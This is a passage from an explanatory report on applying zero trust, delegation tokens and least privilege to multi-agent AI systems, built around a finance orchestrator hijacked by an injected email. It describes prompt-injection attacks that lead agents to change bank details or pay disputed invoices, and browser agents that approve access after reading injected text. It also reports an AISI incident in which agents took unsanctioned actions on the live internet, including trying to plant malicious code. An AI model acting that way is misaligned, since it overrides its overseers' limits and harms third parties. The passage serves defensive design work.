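Higher scores mean more harm. The OpenClaw difference between ordinary and attested labels is negligible, and the other differences need repeating because only one model was tested. Mao and colleagues attribute the result to attestation making the label more credible to the orchestrator. This is plausible, because proving which model a subagent is doesn't prove that its advice is safe. Hiding the labels improved results in 20 of the 24 comparisons across eight measures and three harnesses, but it didn't reliably reduce harm, as the table shows.

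Code can use a verified identity to answer a narrow question, such as whether this caller may contact this subagent, but a model given the same fact may take it as a reason to believe everything the caller writes. The company would therefore do better to have code reject messages that fail verification and to leave notes such as "verified: finance orchestrator" out of the text that the payments subagent reads. Mao and colleagues studied orchestrators judging subagents, so applying their findings to a subagent judging an orchestrator is an extrapolation, but leaving the note out has little downside.

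### NIST's work on agent identity

No settled standard yet defines what an agent's identity should contain. The concept paper by Booth and colleagues is a proposal from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products, and much of it consists of questions. Booth and colleagues ask which metadata an agent's identity needs, whether that metadata should be fixed or last only for one task, whether to tie the identity to particular hardware or software, and what counts as strong authentication for an agent. They list existing standards that might help, including SPIFFE, but no method for attesting a model's weights or system prompt. The project's initial scope also excludes agents from untrusted outside sources, so it would not cover an agent that one of the company's suppliers used to send invoices.

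Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, counts more than 600 formal responses to the paper, which he co-wrote. NIST also asked separately for views on securing AI agents, and Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) finds a consensus in those filings that SP 800-63, NIST's guidelines on digital identity, is the right foundation but incomplete for agents. According to the project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the center has released a summary of the comments and now takes feedback on a rolling basis. Galluzzo is due to speak about the next steps on November 10, 2026. The center plans eventually to publish a practice guide. Until then, each company has to settle even basic questions for itself, such as whether its orchestrator should keep one identity all year or get a new one for October's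 invoices.

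## Authorizing each request on the user's behalf

The payments subagent can pay the company's suppliers only because the finance manager is authorized to pay them and has delegated part of that authority to it through the orchestrator. Even after the payments software has verified which agent is calling, it must still check whom that agent is acting for, what that person allowed, and whether the permission is still valid.

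### Impersonation and delegation

The crudest way for the manager to pass on her authority is to give the orchestrator her password. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a widely used standard for signing in, calls such credential sharing the most pressing security threat to AI agent systems today. Its members see users in many industries giving agents their passwords, API keys and session cookies (the small files that keep a browser signed in). An agent with the manager's password can do everything she can, and the records won't show which of them acted. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*, an opinion piece by a security vendor's chief executive, notes that a log may show that an employee's account opened a system but not whether the employee or an agent was using the account.

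OAuth 2.0 is a framework that lets an application reach someone's data with a token instead of that person's password. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), usually called RFC 8693, specifies how a program can trade one token for another. It allows both impersonation and delegation. Under impersonation, the new token identifies only the user, so the service that receives it cannot tell the program from the user. Under delegation, the token identifies both the user and the program acting for her.

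An impersonation token can also be limited to a narrow scope, a short lifetime or a single use, but only a delegation token lets the payments software detect that an agent is making the call. If the call looks like the manager's own, the software can't apply a rule such as "no agent may change bank details", which alone is a good reason for the company to choose delegation.

RFC 8693 expresses delegation through the actor claim, written "act". A claim is a named fact inside a signed token. For the October invoices, the token that reaches the payments software might contain this:

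```
{
  "aud": "payments-software",
  "sub": "finance-manager",
  "scope": "pay-supplier",
  "exp": "15:20",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payments-subagent",
    "act": { "sub": "orchestrator" }
  }
}
```

The audience, "aud", is the service that may accept the token. The subject, "sub", is the manager, and "exp" is the time the token expires (a real token gives it as a count of seconds). The outer "act" names the agent now acting for her, and the inner one names the agent that acted before it.

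Jones and colleagues make earlier actors, such as the orchestrator named in the inner entry, "informational only" and forbid the receiving service to consider them in access decisions. The payments software may refuse a call because the payments subagent is making it, but not because the nested claim shows that the orchestrator passed it along. A company that wants to refuse certain requests from an orchestrator that has opened outside mail must apply that rule when the subagent exchanges the orchestrator's token, while the orchestrator is still the current actor. Otherwise, it needs a separate trusted record of the delegation path, like the one Khan and Syed's decision program uses.

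### From the manager to the payments software

With token exchange at each step, the manager's authority would travel like this:

1. The manager signs in and approves the job. The company's authorization server, which issues tokens, gives the orchestrator a token with her as subject and the orchestrator as actor.
2. The orchestrator reads the invoices and emails, writes an instruction and sends it to the payments subagent with the token.
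3. Code around the subagent's model sends that token to the authorization server, along with proof of the subagent's own identity, and requests a token for the payments software.
4. The server checks both credentials and decides whether the subagent may act for the manager. A "may_act" claim in the incoming token can name the agents that may.
5. The server issues a new token with fewer rights and a shorter life.
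6. The subagent calls the payments software. The enforcement point in front of it verifies the token and compares the call with the rights the token carries.

Red Hat builds its version with Keycloak, an identity server. The new token still identifies the original user, lists the exchanging program as the actor, and has a different audience. This would improve considerably on the deployments Red Hat describes, in which agents use a fixed name and secret to obtain tokens that don't identify a user.

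RFC 8693 lets the server issue a narrower token but doesn't require it to, because Jones and colleagues leave the tokens' meaning and security properties to each deployment. The subagent can also accidentally request more access than it needs. If it asks for one token with the rights "read" and "write" at both the mailbox and the payments software, it is requesting all four combinations, including the right to write to the mailbox. It can avoid this by requesting a separate token for each service.

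The exchange also does not tie the new token closely to the old one. If the manager cancels the job at 15:05, the subagent's token can remain valid until 15:20 unless the company has built a way to pass the cancellation along. Authenticating the program that requests an exchange is optional, and Jones and colleagues warn that without it, anyone who steals one token can exchange it for others.

### The attenuation rule

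Attenuation means that agents can narrow the rights they pass on but never widen them. For one request in the October job, the rule is:

*R* = *U* ∩ *O* ∩ *S* ∩ *T*

Here *U* is the set of things the user may do, *O* the set the orchestrator may request on her behalf, *S* the set the subagent may do, and *T* the set this task requires, known as the task grant. The symbol ∩ means intersection, so *R*, the effective rights, contains only what appears in all four sets. Where the sets contain limits, the strictest one applies. If the manager may approve $50,000 and the task grant allows $20,000, the subagent may pay up to $20,000. Each additional agent in the chain adds another set to the intersection, which can shrink *R* or leave it unchanged.

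Suppose the grant lets the agents pay suppliers on the company's list, up to $20,000 a payment, before 17:00. Who should write such a grant is a separate difficulty. Suppose also that the manager, the orchestrator and the subagent all have rather generous rights:

| Request | Manager (*U*) | Orchestrator (*O*) | Subagent (*S*) | Task grant (*T*) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a listed supplier $18,400 at 15:00 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
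| Pay a listed supplier $35,000 at 15:00 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| Read the manager's email | Yes | Yes | No | No | Refused |

Instruction A fails at the third row. Only the grant stops it, because the manager may change bank details and a check of her rights alone would have let it through. The payment to the attacker's account then fails too, because that account isn't on the list of each supplier's account. Instruction B is the first row and passes every check. The last row is a little awkward, because the rule that keeps the payments subagent out of the manager's email also keeps it from finding the thread about the dispute.

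In the formula, *O* has to mean what the orchestrator may ask others to do for the user. If it meant only what the orchestrator may do directly, an orchestrator with no access to the payments software could never get an invoice paid, since the intersection would be empty. The sets also have to use the same vocabulary. Jones and colleagues note that each service defines its own scopes, so "finance-write" in one system may include "pay-supplier" in another, and someone has to maintain the translation. An error in the translation can grant a right that the formula appears to exclude.

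### Macaroons

Token exchange relies on a central server to narrow a token's rights at each step. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduced a token, called a macaroon, whose holder can narrow its rights without contacting anyone. A macaroon consists of an identifier, a list of restrictions called caveats, and a single signature that depends on all of them. The signature is computed with HMAC, a function that combines a secret key and a piece of text into a short value from which nobody can feasibly recover the key.

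The authorization server shares a secret key *K* with the payments software. To create the October grant, the server computes:

```
s0 = HMAC(K,  token identifier)
s1 = HMAC(s0, "operation is pay")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "payee is on the supplier list")
s3 = HMAC(s2, "amount is at most $20,000")
s4 = HMAC(s3, "time is before 17:00")
```

Each result becomes the key for the next line. The server gives the orchestrator the identifier, the four caveats and s4, and keeps the earlier values secret.

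To limit the subagent to paying invoice 1102, the orchestrator computes s5 = HMAC(s4, "invoice is 1102") and sends the list with this caveat added and s5 in place of s4. The payments software starts from *K*, repeats all the steps and compares the result with s5. If they match, it checks that the call satisfies every caveat.

The subagent would need s4 to remove the caveat about invoice 1102. It has only s5, and it can't reverse HMAC to recover s4. Deleting or editing an earlier caveat changes every value after it, so the final signature no longer matches. The subagent can easily add a caveat by using s5 as the next key.

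A caveat can also require proof from another service, for example that a person has approved the payment. However, the payments software has to hold *K* or call a service that does, and in the basic scheme anyone who copies a macaroon can use it.

Only the restrictions that the server added before handing over the token bind a hijacked orchestrator. The orchestrator cannot exceed the permissions of the token it received, but it still has s4. After it reads the poisoned email, it can write "invoice is 1187" into a new caveat, and the payments software will accept the result. It can also send the subagent the broad token with no extra caveat.

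### What the $20,000 limit counts

A limit on each payment doesn't limit the number of payments, so the company may also want a limit on the total. A token is poorly suited to enforcing that limit because it doesn't change when it's used. The subagent could present the same token ten times, keeping each payment under $20,000 while spending close to $200,000, so some service has to keep a running total.

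Even then, two subagents working at once can overspend. Each looks up the total, finds $20,000 left and pays $15,000. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a protocol that prevents this. It reserves the amount in one indivisible step, against both a per-transaction limit and a total limit, before issuing a single-use credential. With a total limit of $20,000, Instruction B would pass only if the agents had spent no more than $1,600 before it. The protocol also looks up an agent's authority in the same organizational record that governs human employees and checks how fresh the status information is each time someone relies on it.

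### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler on a commercial computer that many customers shared. The operators had given the compiler permission to write to a protected directory so it could record usage statistics there. The same directory held the billing records. Users could choose where the compiler put its debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The operating system checked the compiler's permission, which covered that directory, and let the output overwrite the records.

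The compiler had its own authority to write statistics and the user's authority to write debugging output, but it couldn't specify to the operating system which one it was using. Hardy's remedy is the capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies an object and carries the right to use it. The user gives the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a file name. A user who has no capability for the billing file cannot pass one on. The compiler uses its own capability to write the statistics.

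The invoice system could issue one capability for each October invoice, permitting payment of the invoiced amount to the account on file. This stops Instruction A, because no capability covers a supplier's bank details. It also limits an attacker to paying real supplier invoices, which would make the attack unattractive to most thieves.

Instruction B is harder. Ordinary code can issue capabilities for the invoices that match a purchase order, and invoice 1187 matches one. To exclude 1187, the code would have to know about the dispute before the orchestrator reads the emails, but finding disputes is part of the job. The orchestrator therefore receives the capability for 1187 and has to decide whether to pass it on.

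Hardy's user named a particular file, and the problem arose because the deputy treated the name as if it carried a right. The finance manager instead describes the invoices she wants paid, and the orchestrator decides which ones fit by reading text, some of it written by the attacker. Joining the right to the object does not protect that choice. The attenuation formula doesn't protect it either, because it removes only the deputy's extra rights and leaves the manager's own, which include the right to pay invoice 1187.

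The manager could choose the invoices herself. According to *Provable Authority*, Google's Agent Payments Protocol records a user's authorization in signed mandates and uses a hash to tie each mandate to the contents of a transaction. If the manager signed a mandate for every invoice, the agents could not substitute another invoice. But she would have to check each invoice for disputes before signing, which is most of what she wanted the orchestrator to do.

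### Checks by session and by request

Rose and colleagues define zero trust by the request but allow access to be granted by the session. This difference matters most when something changes partway through a session. Suppose the subagent opens a session with the payments software at 14:00 and pays six ordinary invoices. At 14:20 the orchestrator opens the poisoned email, and at 14:25 it sends Instruction A. The session is still open, and the credentials have not changed. If the software checks only whether the subagent has a valid session, it will change the bank details.

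The system has to compare every call with the grant, because each call may name a different operation. It can check less often whether the grant should still stand. Between 14:00 and 14:25, for example, the manager might cancel the job or a supplier might drop off the list, and a fresh assessment would reveal either change.

Rose and colleagues' sixth tenet suggests repeating authentication and authorization after a set time, when a subject requests a new resource or modifies one, or when its activity looks anomalous. Changing bank details would be a sensible trigger. The examples do not include the requester having read something new. That omission makes sense for an employee with a laptop, but reading something new is the event most likely to make an orchestrator act against its user. A company could add that trigger, though almost every email would set it off.

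Instruction B passes no matter how often the company checks it, because the supplier, the amount and the time limit are as acceptable at 14:25 as they were at 14:00.

Checking every request should also cause less relative delay between agents than between microservices. A language model often takes seconds to write an instruction, so a rule that runs in a few milliseconds would add little to the total time.

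### Token lifetimes and the September 2026 guidance

A token's lifetime limits how long an outdated decision can stay in force. On September 15, NIST (2026) announced final guidelines on protecting tokens, written with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) for federal agencies and their cloud providers. *CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that access tokens should last no more than an hour, and that services must reject any token that has expired or that names no audience. If the manager's grant runs from 14:00 to 17:00, the orchestrator will need at least three tokens in succession. At each renewal, the authorization server can check whether she has cancelled the job.

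An hour is still a long time for an agent that can send a payment instruction every few seconds, and the company may not be able to fully revoke a token sooner. Biometric Update's *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* reports that the guidelines acknowledge this limit: revoking a token everywhere is not always possible when services can validate it without consulting a central service. A macaroon that the payments software checks with its own copy of *K* has this limit. For payments, it seems worth the extra work to have the software ask the authorization server before each payment, or to issue tokens that last a minute or two.

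The guidelines also forbid writing tokens to logs. Developers of agent systems often log everything the model reads and writes, so the code around the model should attach the token to each call and keep it out of the model's text. NIST separately recommends Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, a protocol that makes a token usable only by a sender that also holds a particular private key. This protects against many thefts but not against a hijacked orchestrator, which uses its own token.

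This narrowing doesn't work if an attacker can forge tokens. Mascellino describes a case in which foreign actors obtained a consumer signing key and used it to forge tokens. Government and business systems failed to validate the tokens properly and accepted them, and the intruders took more than 60,000 emails from one agency. The final guidelines therefore recommend that services verify the signing key, issuer, audience and validity period before giving access. The guidelines are voluntary. They apply to the signed tokens that AI agents use but don't cover the wider risks of agent access, on which NIST and CISA are still developing guidance.

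### Designs made for agents

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) requires authenticated delegation to let a third party verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that the agent has permission for the particular actions. The paper's framework adds a delegation credential to OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, a related identity standard. The credential describes the agent, its permissions and the user, and carries cryptographic signatures.

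South and colleagues illustrate the advantage with an agent that books a flight. The user could put a credit card number and a budget in the prompt, but then the limit holds only if the model complies and nobody tricks it. They would instead have the booking service store the card and enforce the spending limit. In another example, a doctor's agent logs in to a patient portal with ordinary credentials. The agent can read only text, but the portal treats it as a physician and gives it a video assessment along with the written records. The agent bases its diagnosis on the text alone, and the doctor overlooks its standard caveat. A credential that described the agent's limits would let the portal ask for human review. Attenuation would not prevent this error, because the agent had every right it needed.

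South and colleagues list three contributions, none of them an experiment: a case for delegation, a protocol design and a method for turning permissions in ordinary language into access rules. In *SAGA*, Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025) criticize earlier designs for remaining theoretical, and they built their own. SAGA lets users control their agents from registration onwards, and derives tokens that govern which agents may interact and how. Syros and colleagues ran it on several tasks, with agents in different parts of the world and models both on local devices and in the cloud, and report minimal performance overhead and no loss in how well the agents did their tasks. This is useful evidence that access tokens between agents are practical. It doesn't apply to Instruction B, because the manager wants the orchestrator to contact the payments subagent.

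*Agentic JWT* (Goswami, 2025) ties tokens more closely to the task. Each action carries a cryptographic link to what the user intended and, optionally, to a step in a workflow. A chain of signed statements proves which downstream agent may carry out a task. The token identifies an agent by a hash of its prompt, tools and configuration. The poisoned email changes none of these, so the hash would still match. For a company with fixed procedures, the link to workflow steps could be valuable, since a request to change bank details would match no step in paying October's invoices. But paying invoice 1187 would match a step even if someone had disputed the invoice. The token can record only intentions that someone has already put into a checkable form, and that has not yet been done for the condition "nobody has disputed it".

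The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes RFC 8693, is considering several proposals to fill the gaps in it. They are Internet-Drafts, working documents that lapse after six months unless their authors renew or replace them:

- Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, point out that the standard permits nested actors but has no common rules for preserving and validating the chain over several exchanges. They propose six profiles, which differ partly in how much of the chain they disclose.
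- McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, addresses the inconsistent ways in which different kinds of token represent an actor. Existing specifications also lack a consistent way to state what type of entity the actor is, so a service may be unable to apply South and colleagues' first requirement.
- IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026) combines existing standards, including SPIFFE and OAuth. When an agent acts for a user, the user must delegate authority to it, and her context then feeds into each authorization decision and the audit trail.

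A company that runs all its own agents can agree on a token format internally without waiting for a standard. The lack of a standard matters more when a supplier's agent sends a request, because the company's server must then interpret a chain of actors recorded by another company's server. McGuinness's draft expires on November 1, 2026, and the draft by Prasad and colleagues expires on December 17.

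## Least privilege when the task is given in words

Before the company can enforce a task grant, someone who knows what the task requires has to write it. The grant should follow the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder stated in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975): every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". An accident or error then does less damage, and if someone misuses a right, investigators have fewer programs to examine. They also wanted systems to refuse access by default, because people quickly notice a mistaken refusal but may never notice a mistaken permission.

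Least privilege assumes that someone can list the necessary rights before the job starts. This is fairly easy for a payroll program that reads the hours worked, calculates pay and sends payments, because a programmer can go through the code and note every file it opens. An agent that receives its task as a sentence chooses its own steps, so a programmer can't find them in code beforehand.

### Rights that depend on what the agent reads

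For some tasks given in words, limiting an agent's rights is nearly as easy as it is for payroll. FedScoop gives the example of an agent that summarizes the documents in one repository, which may need only read access to one dataset. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives an example at the other extreme, in which a user asks an agent to do whatever an email headed "TODOs for the week" says. Based on the request alone, the agent needs only the right to find that email. But the email asks for a summary of the user's recent mail, posted to the workplace chat service Slack, which takes three more tools. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. To finish the task without forwarding the inbox, a system must grant some new rights and refuse others, even though the legitimate need and the attacker's demand both arrive in text returned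 by a tool.

Even when the tools are obvious, the details of the call may not be. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example request "transfer a quarter of my Citi balance to Chase". Nobody can write the amount into a grant until Citi has returned the balance. Likewise, nobody can list the invoices to pay in the October job until somebody has read the mail.

Developers can sometimes find out which permissions a task needed after it has run. *Aletheia* (2026) takes the permissions that a rule for coding agents requests, removes one, reruns the task and checks whether the resulting software still passes its tests. This makes sense for a rule that agents will use many times, but a company can't rerun a payment to find out which permissions were unnecessary.

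### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

The easy response is to grant an agent more access than the task needs and rely on it to stay within the task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which evaluates frontier AI models for the government, did this with internet access in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cyber security challenge across seven models. AISI gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and deliberately switched off the filters that developers use to prevent misuse.

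In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and has found no evidence of real-world harm.

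None of the agents broke out of the sandbox, their isolated environment. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, therefore calls this an authority failure, in which an agent's available capability exceeds its intended authority. According to AISI, the agents were trying to complete the task it had set, so least privilege matters even when no outside attacker has injected instructions.

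AISI cautions that it saw few events under unusual conditions. In some runs a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that no solution existed within the rules, and AISI can't yet say when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world. Whatever the agents believed, they had more access than the task required, since they needed to download certain tools but could contact almost anyone. AISI is now building finer network controls and will require a justification for internet access instead of granting it by default.

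### Who writes the task grant

Four parties could write the grant for the October invoices:

| Author | Cost | Typical failure | Instruction A |
|---|---|---|---|
| An administrator, using fixed roles | Low, since one role serves many jobs | The role covers every task the agent might get | Passes if the role includes supplier records |
| The user | Her attention on every job | She approves without reading | Fails if she reads carefully |
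| A policy model that reads only the user's request | Some legitimate tasks lack a right they need | It cannot foresee what the agent will learn | Fails if the model interprets the request correctly |
| The orchestrator | Almost none | It writes what an attacker asked for | Passes if the orchestrator has read the poisoned email |

Fixed roles set by an administrator are better than no limits, but not by much, because a role has to cover the whole year's work. If the payments subagent sometimes has to update supplier records, it also holds that permission while it pays October's invoices. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) used 600 invented tasks for a fictional company with six departments, and labelled each task with the permissions it requires from a list of 15. On 100 test tasks, departmental roles removed 27.9% of the risk-weighted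 exposure created by giving every task all 15 permissions. Adding a classifier that read each task's description raised this to 84.4%.

The finance manager knows best what she meant, but she may not be able to express it as a grant. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that users make errors when they must translate their needs into a radically different specification language. The company could instead ask her to approve each tool call. In the benchmark by Sharma and colleagues, 44 of 100 tasks needed at least three tool calls and 26 needed at least five. They argue that it isn't practical for users to check so many calls and that users will turn on automatic approval. If the agent controls a browser, it may even answer the permission request for her. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) reports that text injected into a web page makes browser agents authorize access not named in the task.

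A policy model is a language model that writes the grant before any agent opens the mail. *ClawGuard* (2026) uses one that receives only the system prompt and the user's message. It is instructed to omit permissions the task doesn't require and to queue doubtful kinds of action for the user to decide. Because it never reads the attacker's text, the attacker can't influence it. Given the manager's request, such a model could write "pay listed suppliers at the account on file, and change nothing in the supplier records", which would stop Instruction A. It couldn't exclude invoice 1187, because it wouldn't have read about the dispute.

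This protection disappears if the policy model gets the wrong text. Noyan accepts that the classifier will grant too much when an attacker has poisoned the task description. Between agents, the orchestrator's instruction is the most convenient description to give the policy model, since the subagent already has it. But if that instruction is "change the supplier's bank account, then pay", even a perfectly accurate policy model will classify changing bank details as necessary for the task. The company therefore has to send the policy model the manager's own words by a route that doesn't let the orchestrator edit them.

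The orchestrator shouldn't write the first grant, though it's reasonable to let it narrow one that someone else wrote. It has the most information about which subagent will do what, and it already writes the instructions. But once it has read the poisoned email, it can write a grant that includes the change of bank details. Instruction A then matches its grant, and the enforcement point lets it through. Attenuation doesn't prevent this unless someone else has already written a narrower grant, because the manager herself is allowed to change bank details.

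### How Progent generates and updates a grant

Progent checks an agent's tool calls against a policy, which is a list of rules that allow or forbid a call depending on its details, such as "allow a Slack message if the recipient is alice". Progent blocks any call that matches no rule and returns a message so the agent can try something else. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools.

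The model can then propose changes as the agent works. It first decides whether a tool call could justify a change, without seeing what the call returned. If it decides that one could, it reads the result and drafts a new policy. Let *P* be the current policy, *P′* the proposed one, and *A*(*P*) the set of tool calls that *P* allows. Progent applies the change automatically only if

*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

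The new policy needs approval if it allows anything the old one blocked. An SMT solver, a program that settles logical questions mechanically, compares the two policies, so text that fools the language model can't change the result of the comparison. In the email example, adding the three tools needs approval, but restricting Slack messages to the user's own account doesn't.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticized an earlier version of Progent because hostile tool results might cause the update step to loosen the limits. The solver fixes this problem as long as whoever approves looser limits is careful.

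Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two sets of agent tasks with injected attacks, AgentDojo and ASB. Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, which covers banking, Slack, travel and office work, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB. In both tests, the system automatically approved every wider policy to simulate a careless user. The solver's guarantee therefore contributed little to these results, which mostly reflect how rarely the policy model added the attacker's calls to the policy. On AgentDojo, the first policy alone, with no updates, cut the rate to 2.5%, so most of the protection came from permissions set before the agent read any outside content.

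Only 6% of updates on AgentDojo were requests for wider rights, which suggests that a person could manage to review them by hand. No attack succeeded with a human reviewer, but Shi and colleagues assumed the reviewer had strong security awareness and would reject malicious addresses. Most tests used GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Claude Sonnet 4 was more resistant even without Progent, which reduced its attack success rate from 6.8% to 0.5%. In a further test, a single policy covering a coordinator and six subagents stopped more than 95% of the attacks that had previously succeeded.

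Progent doesn't cover attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs. Shi and colleagues explicitly excluded such attacks, and omitted two AgentDojo attacks that steer an agent towards a different but legitimate hotel. Instruction B is the same kind of attack, so the 1.0% figure is little evidence of how Progent would handle it.

### The 2026 successors

*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) separates a model's choice of a harmful action from a service carrying it out, two events that most tests combine. Five small models handled file, calendar, mail and payment tasks containing injected instructions. Hagverdiyev recorded the request each model made after reading the injected text, then submitted the same request under broad rights and under rights limited to the task. The models chose an action outside the task in 2,054 of 6,374 valid decisions. Broad rights let 1,649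 of those actions through, and the task-specific rights let through none.

The count of zero harmful actions follows almost directly from the definitions, because an action counted as harmful only if it fell outside the grant, and the researcher had written a correct grant for every task. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary code can contain a misled model, but it doesn't show that anyone can write such grants for new tasks. Binding the token to its sender, or moving the decision to an external policy engine, had no further effect on the number of harmful actions.

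In the design by Sharma and colleagues, each receiving server uses a language model to translate the user's request into the call it should receive. If the user asks to pay a quarter of her Citi balance from her Chase account, Chase expects a transfer to Citi of a quarter of the balance Citi reports. Citi signs the balance so that the agent can't change it. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 but asks the user about a payment of $101. The expected call can also include a condition, such as a budget.

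Sharma and colleagues assume that the request is unambiguous and treat ambiguity as a separate problem. For the October invoices, the payments software would also need a trustworthy source for "nobody has disputed it". If the company kept disputes in a register instead of in email threads, the software could require a signed entry showing that an invoice had none, and Instruction B would fail. This would mainly change the company's bookkeeping. Someone other than an orchestrator that reads outside mail would still have to enter each dispute.

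*Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) also attaches a security policy to each user task, but enforces it while the model generates its output, so a forbidden call should never appear.

| System and test | Attacks that worked without task limits | With task limits | Legitimate work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% | Roughly unchanged, according to Shi and colleagues |
| Progent, ASB | 70.3% | 3.9% | Roughly unchanged, according to Shi and colleagues |
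| Hagverdiyev, own scenarios | 8.9% to 37.8%, depending on the model | 0% | No permitted request refused, but final answers not scored |
| Hagverdiyev, six AgentDojo tasks | 11 of 24 runs | 0 of 24 runs | Completed in 5 of 24 runs without limits and 6 of 24 with them |
| Sharma and colleagues, own benchmark | All calls that changed only the details | 0 of 634 calls | All 100 tasks accepted |

### Tasks that lose a right they need

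The last column of the table makes Noyan's results look better than they are. With roles and the classifier together, 23% of the test tasks lacked at least one right they needed. These tasks either fail or go back to the user with a request for more access. The 84.4% reduction in exposure also slightly overstates the benefit, because it counts rights that the system should have left in place.

Noyan compared the classifier, a small model trained for the purpose, with Claude Haiku 4.5 given six examples. At the settings used for the comparison, the classifier withheld a needed right in 21% of tasks and granted at least one unneeded right in 23%. Haiku withheld a needed right in 11% of tasks but granted unneeded ones in 42%. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should withhold needed rights in fewer than 10% of tasks and reach a precision of at least 0.90, meaning nearly all the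 rights it grants are needed. No setting of either model met both conditions.

A better model might not help much, because some permissions are too coarse. Permission to read a database covers both harmless and dangerous reading, and it alone accounted for 34% of the classifier's risk-weighted excess. AISI had the same difficulty with "internet access". Noyan recommends dividing such permissions before spending more on the classifier.

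An agent can continue a job after a refusal. In Hagverdiyev's main experiment, models continued safely after a refusal in 54% to 100% of attempts, depending on the model, though this includes runs in which the model stopped using tools.

### Harm from permitted actions in combination

Each agent's permissions can fit its role while the group's combined permissions are too broad. Suppose a records subagent may change suppliers' bank details, and the payments subagent may only pay suppliers at the account on file. The hijacked orchestrator can ask the records subagent to enter the attacker's account, then ask the payments subagent to pay the supplier. The money goes to the attacker even though both subagents have stayed within their roles. A single grant for the whole October job would prevent this, because the job doesn't require any change to bank details.

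In Help Net Security's *Zero trust AI agents demand a different kind of security*, Chris Webber, a marketing executive at Teleport, argues that actions a system authorizes one at a time can be destructive together, and that companies need limits on groups of agents. Teleport sells products for controlling agents, so he has an interest in the conclusion, but research papers support the underlying point. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) formally defines the failure as a sequence of actions that each pass their own check but together violate a policy. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* gives the example of an assistant that only reads data. If it may read a person's calendar, location, email and contacts, it can infer relationships that none of the four sources discloses. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes limiting both what each agent can reach directly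 and what agents can bring about through one another.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) offers a way to write such limits into a grant. A grant has four parts: the permitted resources *R*, the permitted types of action *A*, the permitted classes of data *D*, and a list *X* of actions that agents may not combine. When one agent delegates to another, the combined grant is

(*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂)

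An agent that delegates a task can remove permissions and add prohibitions, but not the reverse. If the manager's grant prohibits combining "change bank details" with "pay supplier", no agent further down can remove that prohibition. Enforcing it across two subagents, however, requires some component to keep a record of what both have done.

Noyan tested prohibitions of this kind, such as a ban on holding both the right to read a database and the right to make web requests. While the classifier was working, the rules never removed any rights. When the classifier was bypassed, they cut three departments' risk-weighted rights by 11.5% to 13.6% and blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 didn't use both rights but lost one because their department held both. Noyan suggests blocking the second right only after an agent has used the first, but didn't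 test this.

For the October invoices, the payments software is a sensible place for such a rule because it handles every account change and every payment, whichever subagent makes the request. It could block payments to any account changed in the past ten days unless a person confirms the new details with the supplier by telephone. A supplier that really had changed banks might be paid a little later.

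## Assuming that the orchestrator may be compromised

An orchestrator can be working for an attacker even if the company has written every grant correctly. Zero trust starts from this possibility. Rose and colleagues assume that "an attacker is present in the environment", a principle security engineers call assuming breach. Engineers therefore design the system so that an attacker who controls any one part gains little. They do this mainly by limiting lateral movement and applying least privilege.

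Lateral movement between agents can be as simple as sending a message. A hijacked orchestrator doesn't have to break into the payments subagent, because giving it instructions is the orchestrator's job. The company can't remove that ability and still have an orchestrator, but it can limit what the instructions achieve. The trade publication SecurityWeek notes in its account of the NIST text that zero trust reduces the insider threat without eliminating it. An insider with valid credentials can still reach everything those credentials allow. For a hijacked orchestrator, that means everything its subagents will do for it, which the company can quantify in advance.

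### Calculating the damage bound

Suppose the orchestrator opens the poisoned email at 14:20, and the October grant expires at 17:00. The payments subagent may pay up to $20,000 at a time, and the payments software accepts at most one payment a minute. The whole job has a limit of $250,000, of which the agents have already spent $90,000. Twelve invoices that match purchase orders are still unpaid, and together they come to $140,000. The most that the agents can pay after 14:20 is

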